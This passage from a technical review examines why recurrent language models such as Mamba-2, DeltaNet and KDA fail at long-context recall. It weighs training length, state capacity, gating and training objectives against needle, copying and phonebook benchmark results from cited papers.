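Cerruti and colleagues note that Gated DeltaNet's gate fades the entire state, so the model partly loses DeltaNet's ability to change one association without affecting the rest. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) treats this as a general trade-off between reducing interference and preserving memory that might be useful later.

With filler at 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scores seven points below DeltaNet. But its score dropped from 98.4% at 1,000 tokens to 88.4% at 2,000 and then rose slightly as the text got longer, so the fact doesn't seem to fade steadily.

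### Limits of the explanation

The case study varies the update rule while keeping the training data and parameter count fixed, so it is good evidence that the rule matters. The effect is smaller on more natural tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the models on six datasets that require recalling details from documents of up to 2,000 tokens. DeltaNet averaged 26.2, Mamba-2 29.8 and Gated DeltaNet 30.6, compared with 37.0 for a Transformer. The researchers attribute the small gap between the three recurrent models to repetition errors, which small language models without instruction training often make regardless of their update rule.

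*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) argues more generally that the delta rule gives better recall than the additive rule for a given state size. But two models that use the delta rule got very different results with the same kind of filler. The DeltaNet in the case study scored 98.8% on S-NIAH-1 at 8,000 tokens, while the distilled DeltaNet of Haller and colleagues scored zero at 2,000, so the formula alone can't account for the zero.

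Gated DeltaNet's score on S-NIAH-2 also collapsed, from 92.2% at 4,000 tokens to 29.6% at 8,000. If only the text after the needle mattered, it should have scored at least 46% at 8,000, because half of the needles in those prompts lie within the last 4,000 tokens. The text before the needle must therefore also lower the score, even though the gate is meant to clear such text. The longer prompts are twice the training length, so the gates may never have learned to handle that much text.

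## Third explanation: the model has run past its training length

Gated DeltaNet's recall from essays collapsed once the text exceeded the model's training length, and the third explanation is that exceeding this length caused the collapse. A recurrent model can process text of any length, but during training its layers only encounter the states that build up within the training length. If the state keeps changing after that point, the layers have to read and update states unlike those they were trained on, and recall can fail throughout the text even if the state has plenty of room. This could also explain many of the low scores of Haller and colleagues' student models, which were probably trained on sequences of 512 tokens.

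### Mamba-2 loses recent facts too

The best-known case is Mamba-2, whose passkey recall collapses between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues spaced the passkeys evenly through the text, and when the text was too long the models missed even very recent ones. The earlier text must be harming recall of the later text, because a model that merely forgets should still recall the last few thousand tokens of any text.

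Recall collapses past the training length, but it is unclear how far past, because papers disagree about what that length was. Chen and colleagues say the public Mamba-2 models were trained on 8,000-token sequences, which would put the collapse just past the training length. Huang and several later papers say the same family of models was trained on 2,048-token sequences. If they are right, recall survives to four times the training length and collapses somewhere between four and eight times.

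Chen and colleagues think that Mamba-2 fails because it never learned to forget. In three of the eight heads they examined in the 370-million-parameter model, more than 99.7% of the first token's strength remained after 8,000 tokens. This implies an average gate of about 0.9999996, or a half-life of nearly two million tokens. These heads have a decay in their formula but in practice behave like plain linear attention, so every past token interferes with every later read from memory.

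They also made the model forget without retraining it. One method multiplied every gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The change to the gate halves a fact's strength about every 6,900 tokens. Another method subtracted what remained of an older state from the current one, leaving only the contributions of a recent window of tokens. Both methods reduced the rise in prediction error on long texts.

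This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an older trick tested alongside these methods also lowered prediction error. The trick shrinks the quantity that sets both the decay and the write strength in Mamba-2, so the gates move closer to one and the heads retain more. If a lack of forgetting were the whole problem, retaining more should have raised the error, although the weaker writes may have compensated. Lower prediction error also did not mean better recall, since accuracy was close to zero at every depth and length when Chen and colleagues tried the same trick on passkeys.

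Chen and colleagues' most telling result comes from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 that they trained from scratch on 512-token sequences and tested along the way. With more training, it got better at recalling passkeys within 512 tokens and worse in longer texts. Training only scores predictions inside the 512 tokens, so it never penalizes a head for failing to clear its contents. They call this "state overparameterization". The state is so large for the training text that the model can predict well without forgetting anything, much as an oversized network can memorize a small dataset.

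### Two laws for training length and recall length

If this is right, a model with a larger state needs longer training sequences before it learns to forget. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes at different lengths and then gave each one prompts of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss never rose above twice the highest loss within its training length. The shortest training length that passed this test followed a straight line:

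T_forget = 5.172 N − 4.469

They also looked for the longest text from which each model could recall more than 95% of passkeys, and fitted an exponential:

T_recall = 4.756 (1.365ᴺ − 1) − 0.742

The formulas fit the reported results if N is the size of the whole model's state in millions of numbers and T is in thousands of tokens. The 370-million-parameter model has N = 12.9, which gives a T_forget of about 62,000 tokens and a T_recall of about 258,000. Chen and colleagues report near-perfect recall at 256,000. The state matrices alone hold 12.6 million numbers, so the 12.9 million probably includes the numbers stored by the short convolution. With N = 12.6, the formulas give about 61,000 and 233,000 tokens.

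The table applies both laws to all six model sizes.

| Parameters | State size (whole model) | T_forget (tokens) | T_recall (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.8 million | Below zero | 600 |
| 47 million | 1.6 million | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 7,900 | 4,500 |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,400 | 15,700 |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,200 | 258,000 |
| 780 million | 19.3 million | 95,400 | 1.9 million |

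The last row is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues found that the 780-million-parameter model still failed at training lengths below 128,000 tokens, and they lacked the resources to train it on longer sequences. This fits the law only if they tested no training lengths between about 95,000 and 128,000 tokens. The straight line also can't hold for very small states, because it would give them negative training lengths.

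I put even less weight on the exact shape of the recall curve. It has three free constants, and most of the evidence for a steep rise comes from the 370-million-parameter model. Chen and colleagues also picked the checkpoints that did best on the passkey task, and noted that checkpoints with very similar loss could differ a lot on it. They trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so the recall measured at 256,000 may not be past the training length.

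Recall length could grow exponentially with state size here because the haystack repeats. Chen and colleagues point out that a longer passkey text contains hardly any more information, while the number of possible states grows exponentially with the state's size. Two of these haystacks differ only in their number of repetitions, and recording a number up to T takes just log₂ T bits, so each extra bit of state could double the length. The growth in the fitted law is far slower, with recall length doubling for every 2.2 million extra numbers in the state. The counting argument therefore allows exponential growth but doesn't explain its rate.

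A model doesn't even need to count the repetitions. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a different kind of memory, whose contents stop changing after 14 repetitions of the filler in one model and 21 in another. The needle changes the contents, but they settle again after a similar number of repetitions, and further filler doesn't affect the answer. The contents never settle when the filler is essays, so there is no reason to expect the recall law to hold for essays.

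### The unexplored states hypothesis

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that models fail on long texts when training has covered only some of the states that long texts produce. This "unexplored states hypothesis" does not assume that the state is overloaded. A recurrent model computes its output from the current token and the state. The tokens at position 10,000 of a text look much like those at position 1,000, but the state may look quite different.

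In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the state almost doubles between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, mostly because of a few heads. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper change in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On one dataset, the largest state norm (a measure of the overall size of the state's numbers) rose from 175 at 2,000 tokens to 893 at 4,000. On another, it stayed near 160 until 4,000 tokens and reached 876 at 8,000. The smallest norms shrank over the same range.

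To measure how much old text affects a model, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare its next-token probabilities with and without the beginning of the text. They call the difference Effective Remembrance:

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ |q(w | x₀ … x_T) − q(w | xₜ … x_T)|, summed over every token w in the vocabulary

Here q is the model's predicted probability. A value of 0 means removing everything before position t doesn't change the prediction, and a value of 1 means the predictions with and without that text don't overlap. In ordinary text, the first few tokens should hardly affect a prediction 8,000 tokens later, but they strongly affected the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The value measures influence rather than recall, and a model can react strongly to the start of a text without being able to retrieve anything from it.

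Like Chen and colleagues, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that training a model for longer makes the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences could handle longer texts until it had trained on more than about 13 billion tokens, which is 7.5 times the standard amount for its size.

### Changing the state at the start of training sequences

Models normally start every training sequence with a state of zeros. If unfamiliar states are the problem, training from other starting states should help, even if the sequences stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the public Mamba-2 models for 100 extra steps with four kinds of starting state.

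| Starting state | Effect on perplexity in long texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise, with the same spread everywhere | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
| Fitted noise, matching the mean and spread of each head's final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, still fails at 1.3 billion |
| State passing: the final state from a different text | Works for all three sizes up to 32,000 tokens |
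| Truncated backpropagation: the final state from the previous chunk of the same text | About the same as state passing |

The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the models did. After 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences kept a steady perplexity up to 128,000 tokens. State passing also worked for the original Mamba and GLA.

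These results count against a simple version of the overload account. State passing increased the 130-million-parameter model's state norm at almost every position, yet the model no longer failed. A large state is evidently harmless if the model has been trained to use it. But Effective Remembrance also fell, especially for distant tokens, so the models learned to depend less on old text, as Chen and colleagues would expect.

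The two papers differ on how long the training sequences need to be. Chen and colleagues also started each sequence from the final state of the previous one, in chains of 12, but still concluded that the 370-million-parameter model needs training sequences of about 60,000 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu needed only 2,048. The difference may come from the tests, since a model that works at 128,000 tokens could still fail before reaching a million.

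### Steady perplexity does not show recall

The extension to 128,000 tokens was measured by perplexity. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu count a model as successful if its perplexity at later positions never rises above its best value within the training length. A model that ignored everything except the last 2,048 tokens could pass. Chen and colleagues' sliding window does almost exactly this, and it would discard any needle outside the window.

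In practice, too, a model can predict text well but recall details poorly. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a method meant to improve language modelling with long contexts without recalling every detail. On RULER's three single-needle tasks, a Transformer with full attention did far better than this method, especially in long texts.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu raise this objection themselves and answer it with three tasks. One is BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning questions in long texts. State passing improved a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on this task, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning, and the model kept reasonable scores up to 256,000 tokens. This is the best evidence that state passing helps a model use distant facts. The few-example result is more relevant because the model had not been trained on the task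 in that setting.

The passkey result is more impressive but less informative. The 780-million-parameter model recalled every passkey at 256,000 tokens after training on 2,048-token examples. However, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on the passkey task, computed the loss only on the passkey tokens, and used fitted noise instead of state passing. A model trained this way can learn to ignore the filler, and Chen and colleagues note that such a model could in theory handle passkey texts of any length. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is still useful, because fitted noise at least doubled the length at which the models could solve the task.

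The copying experiment used small models trained from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested on strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to only 47%, though this is still a clear gain on a task that requires every detail.

State passing may fix reading more than storage, because the training signal stops at the start of each sequence. An error in a later sequence therefore cannot correct what the model wrote in an earlier one. In *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, Jiang (2026) blocked the training signal at every 128th token. A Gated DeltaNet trained this way scored 0.6% on MQAR, close to chance, compared with 96.3% with the full signal.

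### Skipping tokens and adding dropout

Other researchers have extended Mamba's usable length by reducing how many tokens of a long text update parts of the state. DeciMamba removes less important tokens in the deeper layers. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) keeps every token but divides the state's channels into local ones, which hold only recent text, and global ones, which reach back over the whole training length. In the global channels, tokens whose write strength falls below a threshold neither enter the state nor cause it to decay. The method sets the threshold so that the total decay over the long text matches the total decay over a training sequence. It needs no retraining and raised accuracy on a set of long-document tasks by up to 4.8 times.

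Ye and colleagues give the opposite diagnosis from Chen and colleagues. They argue that global channels fail because decay accumulates past the training length and erases distant tokens. The two diagnoses could both be right, but about different parts of a model. A head with gates of 0.9999996 forgets very little over 16,000 tokens and keeps accumulating text, while one with gates of 0.9995 keeps 37% of a fact after 2,000 tokens and almost nothing after 16,000. The norms that Lu and colleagues measured are consistent with this, since the largest grew while the smallest shrank. Skipping tokens reduces both the fading and the number of writes, so it would help in either case, and its success does not show which diagnosis is correct.

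Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, treat the failure as ordinary overfitting and apply a standard remedy called dropout, which sets random numbers inside the network to zero during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on another 0.5 billion tokens and tested it on S-NIAH-1. The original model scored 100% at 8,000 tokens and zero at 16,000. Extra training without dropout changed neither score. With dropout just before each layer's input projection, the model scored 100% at 16,000 tokens and between 23% and 45% at 32,000, depending on the type of dropout.

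This is the clearest evidence for the third explanation. The state size and update rule stayed the same, and the comparison without dropout rules out the extra training as the cause. A hard limit on what the state can hold therefore can't explain the original model's score of zero at 16,000 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in Transformers, which have no fixed-size state to fill.

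Harder tasks improved much less. Dropout raised the model's average score across all of RULER at 16,000 tokens from 0.4% to about 13%, compared with about 50% at 2,000. A similar gap remained when Jiang rescaled the training signal as it passed backward through a Gated DeltaNet trained on 1,000-token sequences, which raised its MQAR score at 128,000 tokens from 25.6% to 41.7%. Every test length used 128 stored pairs, so the remaining errors don't come from having more facts to store. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since Jiang tuned the method on the same test lengths.

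### Slopes as well as cliffs

Recall does not always collapse suddenly when a model runs past its training length. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tests models that generate text in blocks and were trained on 1,024-token sequences. The version with Mamba layers recalled 76% of passkeys at 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000. The version with softmax attention dropped to 12% at 2,000 tokens and zero at 16,000.

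The update rule also matters. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data at a length of 2,000 tokens. On S-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 99.8%, Mamba-3 88.2%, Mamba-2 62.0% and the Transformer 0%. With essays as the haystack, Gated DeltaNet fell to 49.8% and Mamba-2 to 11.8%. All four models were equally far past their training length, so length alone can't explain the differences.

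Training length also doesn't determine where a given architecture fails. This Mamba-2 failed to retrieve more than a third of the needles at 4,000 tokens, while the public 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Vasylenko and colleagues tested retrieved all of them at 8,000. If both models were trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, something else in their training must explain the difference.

What the model reads can also make its state abnormal, even when the text is no longer than the training length. Chen and colleagues fed two other recurrent models, HGRN2 and RWKV-6, a prompt containing only line breaks, and perplexity rose well before the training length. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Gated DeltaNet-2 states grew until training failed, on sequences of the training length.

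## Fourth explanation: training does not teach the model to use its room

Models can also fail on texts that fit within their training length, where an unfamiliar length can't be the cause. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a KDA model on 4,096-token sequences, and with the standard prompt it returned the number hidden in 4,000 tokens of essays only 55% of the time. They think such models have room for far more than they recall, and that ordinary training rewards recall too little for the models to learn it.

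### Ordinary text rarely rewards recall

Next-token prediction teaches a model to recall earlier text only as far as this improves its predictions. To measure how often recall helps, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four recurrent models and a softmax model on 15 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on another 16 million. They picked pairs of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same text and were rare elsewhere (at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens). For example, if a story calls a boat the Maribel Tern, a model with good recall can predict "Tern" the next time it reads "Maribel".

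The table shows the softmax model's loss (prediction error, measured in nats) and how far each recurrent model's loss is above or below it. An extra 0.33 nats of loss means the model typically gives the right token about 28% less probability.

| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens except repeated rare pairs | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
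| Repeated rare pair, under 512 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare token, 512 or more back, now after a different token | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Rare token, 512 or more back, again after the same token | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

The recurrent models nearly match softmax attention on most tokens but do much worse on pairs from far back. In the last two rows, the gap is small when a rare token returns after a different word, but large when it follows the same word both times, which gives softmax attention an exact cue to search for. This suggests that the recurrent models are nearly as good at predicting that the boat will come up again, but much worse at using "Maribel" to look up "Tern".

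Repeated rare pairs make up 1.7% of the tokens, and those repeated from at least 512 tokens back make up 0.3%. If KDA closed its gap with the softmax model on these distant pairs, its average loss would fall by about 0.001 nats, from roughly 2.34. KDA's average loss is already lower than the softmax model's because it does slightly better on most tokens, which outweighs doing much worse on a few. Training minimizes the average loss, so the deficit on those few tokens has little effect on training. Better recall may reduce the loss more on other data. With the same tokenizer, rare repeated pairs made up 3.8% of tokens in part of the Pile, a more varied collection of text.

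But the softmax model learned recall from the same text, so the scarcity of such pairs can't be the whole explanation. Something about recurrent models must also make recall harder for them to learn.

### Recall is harder for recurrent models to learn

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did more than 3,000 training runs on MQAR and string copying. Softmax attention learned both tasks at a wide range of learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range, which a coarser search could easily miss. With a well-chosen rate, it solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, where earlier results had suggested it would fail.

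The model's shape mattered too. A 12-layer Mamba with a width of 1,408 copied perfectly, while a 24-layer one with a width of 1,024 and the same number of parameters scored 16%. If both used the same state dimension, total storage doesn't explain the deeper model's failure, because its whole state held about 45% more numbers, though fewer in each layer.

Decay may be one reason for the difficulty. During training, the error signal from a wrong answer travels back through the text to the token where the model should have stored the fact. Each gate on the way multiplies this signal, just as it multiplies the stored fact. With gates of 0.99, a fact from 1,000 tokens back keeps about 0.004% of its strength, and the signal that would train the head to keep it shrinks by the same factor. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that this is why DeltaNet, which has no decay, was as stable to train as softmax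 attention. Consistent with this, *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports much better copying and recall when Mamba-type layers start training in a form close to plain linear attention, which also has no decay.

Irrelevant text between a fact and the question makes recall harder. Boesch and Wee (2026) trained very small models to test this in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. A Gated DeltaNet recalled 98% of the values from a list of 32 pairs. When the list had only four pairs but was followed by distracting tokens, the model did no better than chance, even at the shortest length tested, while softmax attention scored 100%.

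They then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, from zero up to the full distance. The same architecture now scored above 80% in seven of ten training runs, and perfectly in some of them. Asking about more pairs in each sequence, without varying the distance, worked in only one run of ten. These models read the text in both directions, but left-to-right models trained with both changes also succeeded in five of ten runs. The range of distances apparently mattered more than the number of questions. However, Boesch and Wee also report that much larger models trained in a similar way did no better than chance on tokens outside their recall training, so the method may teach a narrower skill than general recall.

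### One layer can hold thousands of facts

Better training can help only if the state has room to spare. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the available room by training small models on MQAR alone. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the models approached about 32 correct answers under every update rule tested, although those with gates took longer. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, DeltaNet and plain linear attention recalled about one association for every 32 numbers in the state, and this ratio stayed roughly the same when the state was four times smaller or larger. With a vocabulary of 32,768, plain linear attention recalled one for every 36 numbers.

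Varying the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, or dividing the same state into different numbers of heads, usually made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly as the lists grew, as one would expect from interference.

These ratios are close to what the noise calculation for random keys predicts. Half the vocabulary served as values, so the model had to pick from 4,096 candidates. With that many candidates, predicted recall is 50% when the state holds S/16.6 pairs, which gives about S/33 correct answers. Dedicated training therefore seems to bring plain linear attention close to its practical limit.

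A layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, so it should store about 3,600 associations by the S/36 ratio. To check this, they trained single layers of this size on increasingly long lists. With 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 values and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. These results support the earlier estimate that a 4,096-token haystack would not fill even one such layer, and the language models have 20.

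This limit applies to a layer that does nothing else, with keys that training has spread out for that purpose. A language model also needs its state for grammar, topic and other information that helps it predict text. Koren and colleagues, whose theory predicts similar scaling, caution that nobody has yet shown that their law applies directly to language modelling.

### A language model can learn to copy

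Copying can test the same capacity in a complete language model. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their DeltaNet and softmax models a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and counted the correct predictions in the second copy under teacher forcing. With passages of 2,048 tokens, both copies fit within the training length. The softmax model predicted 95.4% of the second copy's tokens correctly, and DeltaNet predicted 56%. DeltaNet gets roughly half of the tokens right even without seeing the passage first, so the first copy hardly helped it.

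With passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to almost exactly that 50% baseline. This result is harder to interpret because the two copies together are twice as long as the training sequences. The softmax model also failed at this length, at 33%.

Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. At 16,384 tokens it predicted 62% of the passage, and more training on long passages raised that to 98%. The state stayed the same size, so it had always been big enough to hold these passages. In separate tests, single layers trained to copy random tokens also recalled thousands of them, though KDA and GLA did much worse because many of their gates erased what the layer had stored.

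But copy training badly damaged ordinary prediction. DeltaNet's accuracy on text with no earlier copy to draw on fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. A defender of the capacity view could argue that the state had been full of other useful information, which the model gave up to make space for the passage. The damage could also have come from training on copying alone, which changes the weights but does nothing to preserve ordinary prediction. Rewarding recall while the model continues to learn ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

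### Rewarding recall during pretraining

In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) changed the training tasks. They argue that a model can predict most tokens from nearby text, and that developers often remove repeated passages from training data, which leaves even fewer chances to learn copying. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a changing mix of tasks, such as reproducing a passage, retrieving a marked part of it, and restoring shuffled text.

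Their main recurrent model was Hawk, whose state is a single gated vector per layer. They pretrained one version on next-token prediction alone and another on the mix, briefly fine-tuned both on phonebooks in the same way, and tested them on phonebooks of 750 to 800 entries. The version pretrained only on next-token prediction did poorly even when asked for one number. The version trained on the mix got that one number right in all 1,024 test phonebooks, though its accuracy fell as it was asked for more numbers, up to 32.

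This version could also read the prompt in both directions, which helps on some tasks more than the new objectives do. On SQuAD's questions about passages, the model scored 16.6% with ordinary training, 27.2% with the new objectives alone, and 55.8% when it could also read in both directions. On phonebooks, though, the left-to-right version trained with the new objectives also did far better than the one with ordinary pretraining. The new objectives barely reduced general ability, with an average of 39.0% on 21 standard benchmarks before instruction tuning, against 39.1% for ordinary training.

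Lindqvist and Orvieto instead kept next-token prediction and left-to-right reading, and tried two smaller changes. The first, sentence repetition, copies stretches of text averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same training sequence. At a repetition rate of 10%, rare repeated pairs rise from 1.7% to 2.86% of tokens. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) had already found that models learn associative recall faster when the training data contains repetition. Short copies at many distances worked better than appending a second copy of the whole sequence, which fits Boesch and Wee's finding about varied distances.

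The second change gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. It is a modified version of LongCE, a loss function from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), and works as follows:

1. The model predicts each token twice, once from all the text so far and once from a recent window of at most 512 tokens.
2. The method divides the probability of the correct token in the first prediction by its probability in the second.
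3. If this ratio is above about 2.7 and the window held at least 128 tokens, the ratio becomes the token's weight, up to a maximum of 5. All other tokens have a weight of 1.
4. Training minimizes the weighted average of the usual losses on the full text, −Σ wᵢ log pᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of token i and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives it.

For example, if distant text raises the probability of the right word from 5% to 20%, that word gets four times the weight. The method can only strengthen recall that the model has already begun to learn, because a distant clue that the model can't yet use doesn't change its prediction, so the token gets no extra weight. Repetition helps here because it adds many places where an earlier sentence reveals the next word.

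The table shows the results for models of about 340 million parameters. "Late" means the change applied only to the last 20% of training. Extraction is the average accuracy on two tasks that ask for details from documents, and question answering is the average on four. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Training | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | Standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
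| KDA | Repetition, late | 31.1 | 30.7 | 28.2 |
| KDA | Reweighting, late | 29.5 | 35.2 | 29.2 |
| KDA | Both, late | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| KDA | Both, throughout | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Softmax | Standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax | Both, late | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

With both changes throughout training, KDA's extraction score more than doubled and came close to that of the standard softmax model. Its perplexity rose by 1.8 but stayed below the softmax model's. This largely answers the objection from copying, because recall improved greatly with little loss in ordinary prediction.

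Starting early raised extraction by almost ten points over the late version without increasing perplexity. In smaller models of about 60 million parameters, Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise found that repetition throughout training gave more than twice the gain of late repetition on prompts that reuse the document's wording. Blouir and colleagues tried adding their tasks in a second stage of pretraining, without success. Recall may be easier to learn before the model has settled into other ways of predicting text.

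The remaining gap to softmax attention depends on how the softmax model was trained. On rare pairs from at least 512 tokens back, both changes together gave all four recurrent models a lower loss than the standard softmax model. But the changes also helped the softmax model. The recurrent models trailed by 0.33 to 0.56 nats when all models had standard training, and by 0.22 to 0.34 nats when all had the same late changes, so better training removed only about 30% to 40% of the gap.

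### Uneven gains on needle tests

When Lindqvist and Orvieto used both changes throughout training, KDA's average score on the four single-needle tasks with the standard prompt rose from 37.2% to 54.4%. With the late version, it reached only 39.3%. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Length | KDA, standard training | KDA, both throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH-2 (number in essays) | 2K | 81 | 99 |
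| S-NIAH-2 | 4K | 55 | 40 |
| S-NIAH-2 | 8K | 11 | 97 |
| S-NIAH-3 (UUID in essays) | 2K | 5 | 85 |
| S-NIAH-3 | 4K | 4 | 12 |
| S-NIAH-3 | 8K | 1 | 4 |
| MK-NIAH-1 (four similar needles) | 2K | 25 | 59 |
| MK-NIAH-1 | 4K | 21 | 51 |
| MK-NIAH-1 | 8K | 7 | 48 |

Recall of UUIDs at 2,000 tokens rose from 5% to 85%, though both models have the same state size and update rule, so neither can explain the original failure. The text is also well within the training length. On MK-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens, KDA also came close to the standard softmax model's 58%, which means much of its confusion between similar needles came from training. On S-NIAH-2, recall improved most at twice the training length.

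Some scores fell sharply instead. Late repetition lowered S-NIAH-2 scores at 4,000 tokens from 48% to 21% for Gated DeltaNet, from 24% to 11% for DeltaNet and from 30% to 7% for GLA, all with the standard prompt. Late reweighting raised these three models' scores to between 79% and 88% but lowered KDA's from 55% to 5%. Adding a colon to the prompt raised KDA's score to 91%, which shows that the number was still in its state.

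Even the colon prompt didn't always help. With both late changes, Gated DeltaNet's score with that prompt fell from 72% to 4% on the same task, although the model still predicted 88% of the answer's tokens under teacher forcing and scored 88% with the exact prefix. Each result comes from one training run, so a collapse at one length might not recur in another. But the results do show that a model can improve at recall in general and still fail a particular needle test.

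Training also changed results that had seemed to follow from the update rule. GLA has no delta rule to stop repeated filler from building up in its state, and with the colon prompt it scored 4% on S-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens. After both late changes it scored 94%, so an additive rule doesn't prevent a model from learning this task, though it may make the task harder to learn.

The better training did not fix every failure. At 4,000 tokens, KDA with both changes throughout still returned only 12% of UUIDs, or 57% with the exact prefix. The softmax model, with only the late changes, returned 87% and 98%. A separate test on the 60-million-parameter KDA suggests that longer text remains a problem. With a higher rate of repetition, the model's accuracy at copying a span from 512 tokens back rose from 18% to 45% near the 1,000th token, but only from 10% to 18% near the 4,000th. The distance was the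 same, so either the extra text before the span made it harder to recall, or the training taught the model less about late positions.

When the haystack consisted entirely of needles, every recurrent model still scored close to zero, with or without the changes. Such a 4,000-token prompt holds perhaps 150 to 200 numbers, or up to 1,400 digits, well below what one layer can store after dedicated training. To tell such similar needles apart, a model has to carry each key word forward and attach it to every digit of its number, and neither repetition nor reweighting taught the models to do this reliably.

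## Fifth explanation: the gates decide too early what to keep

According to the fifth explanation, recall fails because when the model reads the needle, the gates treat it much like the text around it. In a standard needle test the question comes last, so the gates have little information about what to keep. But gates can also fail when the question comes first. Each layer sets its gates from the current token's vector at that depth, and that vector may need many layers before it reflects a question from far back in the text.

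In Mamba-2, where a single positive number Δₜ sets both the decay and the write, the update is

Sₜ = exp(−aΔₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here, a is a positive constant that the head has learned. When a = 1, setting Δₜ to 0.001 keeps 99.9% of the old state and barely writes the new token. Setting Δₜ to 2 keeps 14% of it and writes the token 2,000 times as strongly. To keep a needle, a head needs a large Δₜ at the needle and a small Δₜ at every later token.

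### Asking the question first

If the name to look up comes before the phonebook, the model needs to keep only one entry. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, so the size of the state shouldn't limit recall. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* with a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained all three on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096.

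With the phonebook first, the Transformer answered almost perfectly up to its training length, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes beyond about 500 tokens. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens didn't fix this. The wrong answers generally had several of the correct number's digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

Naming the person before the phonebook helped both recurrent models, but their accuracy still fell before the text reached 4,096 tokens and remained below the Transformer's. The test used only 20 random phonebooks at each length, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports a similar test with 500 phonebooks at each length, then examines the models' internals to find the cause.

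### One word that marks the right entry

The tests used two Mamba-2 models, the 8-billion-parameter model that Waleffe and colleagues released and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI tuned for instructions and code. Each prompt explains the task, gives two example entries, names the person twice, lists the phonebook and then repeats the request.

The models did worse as the phonebook grew. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the right entry and changed nothing else, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled. Accuracy still declined with length, but much less. Codestral Mamba, which they tested on up to 500 entries, showed the same trend.

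The longest phonebook for the 8-billion-parameter model had 200 entries of 15 to 17 tokens each, or at most about 3,400 tokens, so the model was failing within its training length. The state was also the same size with and without the mark, so a shortage of storage alone can't explain the difference.

To find out what the states contained, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the target's profession from the state of one layer. The probes did better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the entry was marked. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the model fails on the unmarked entry because it stores the entry badly, rather than because it can't read it back.

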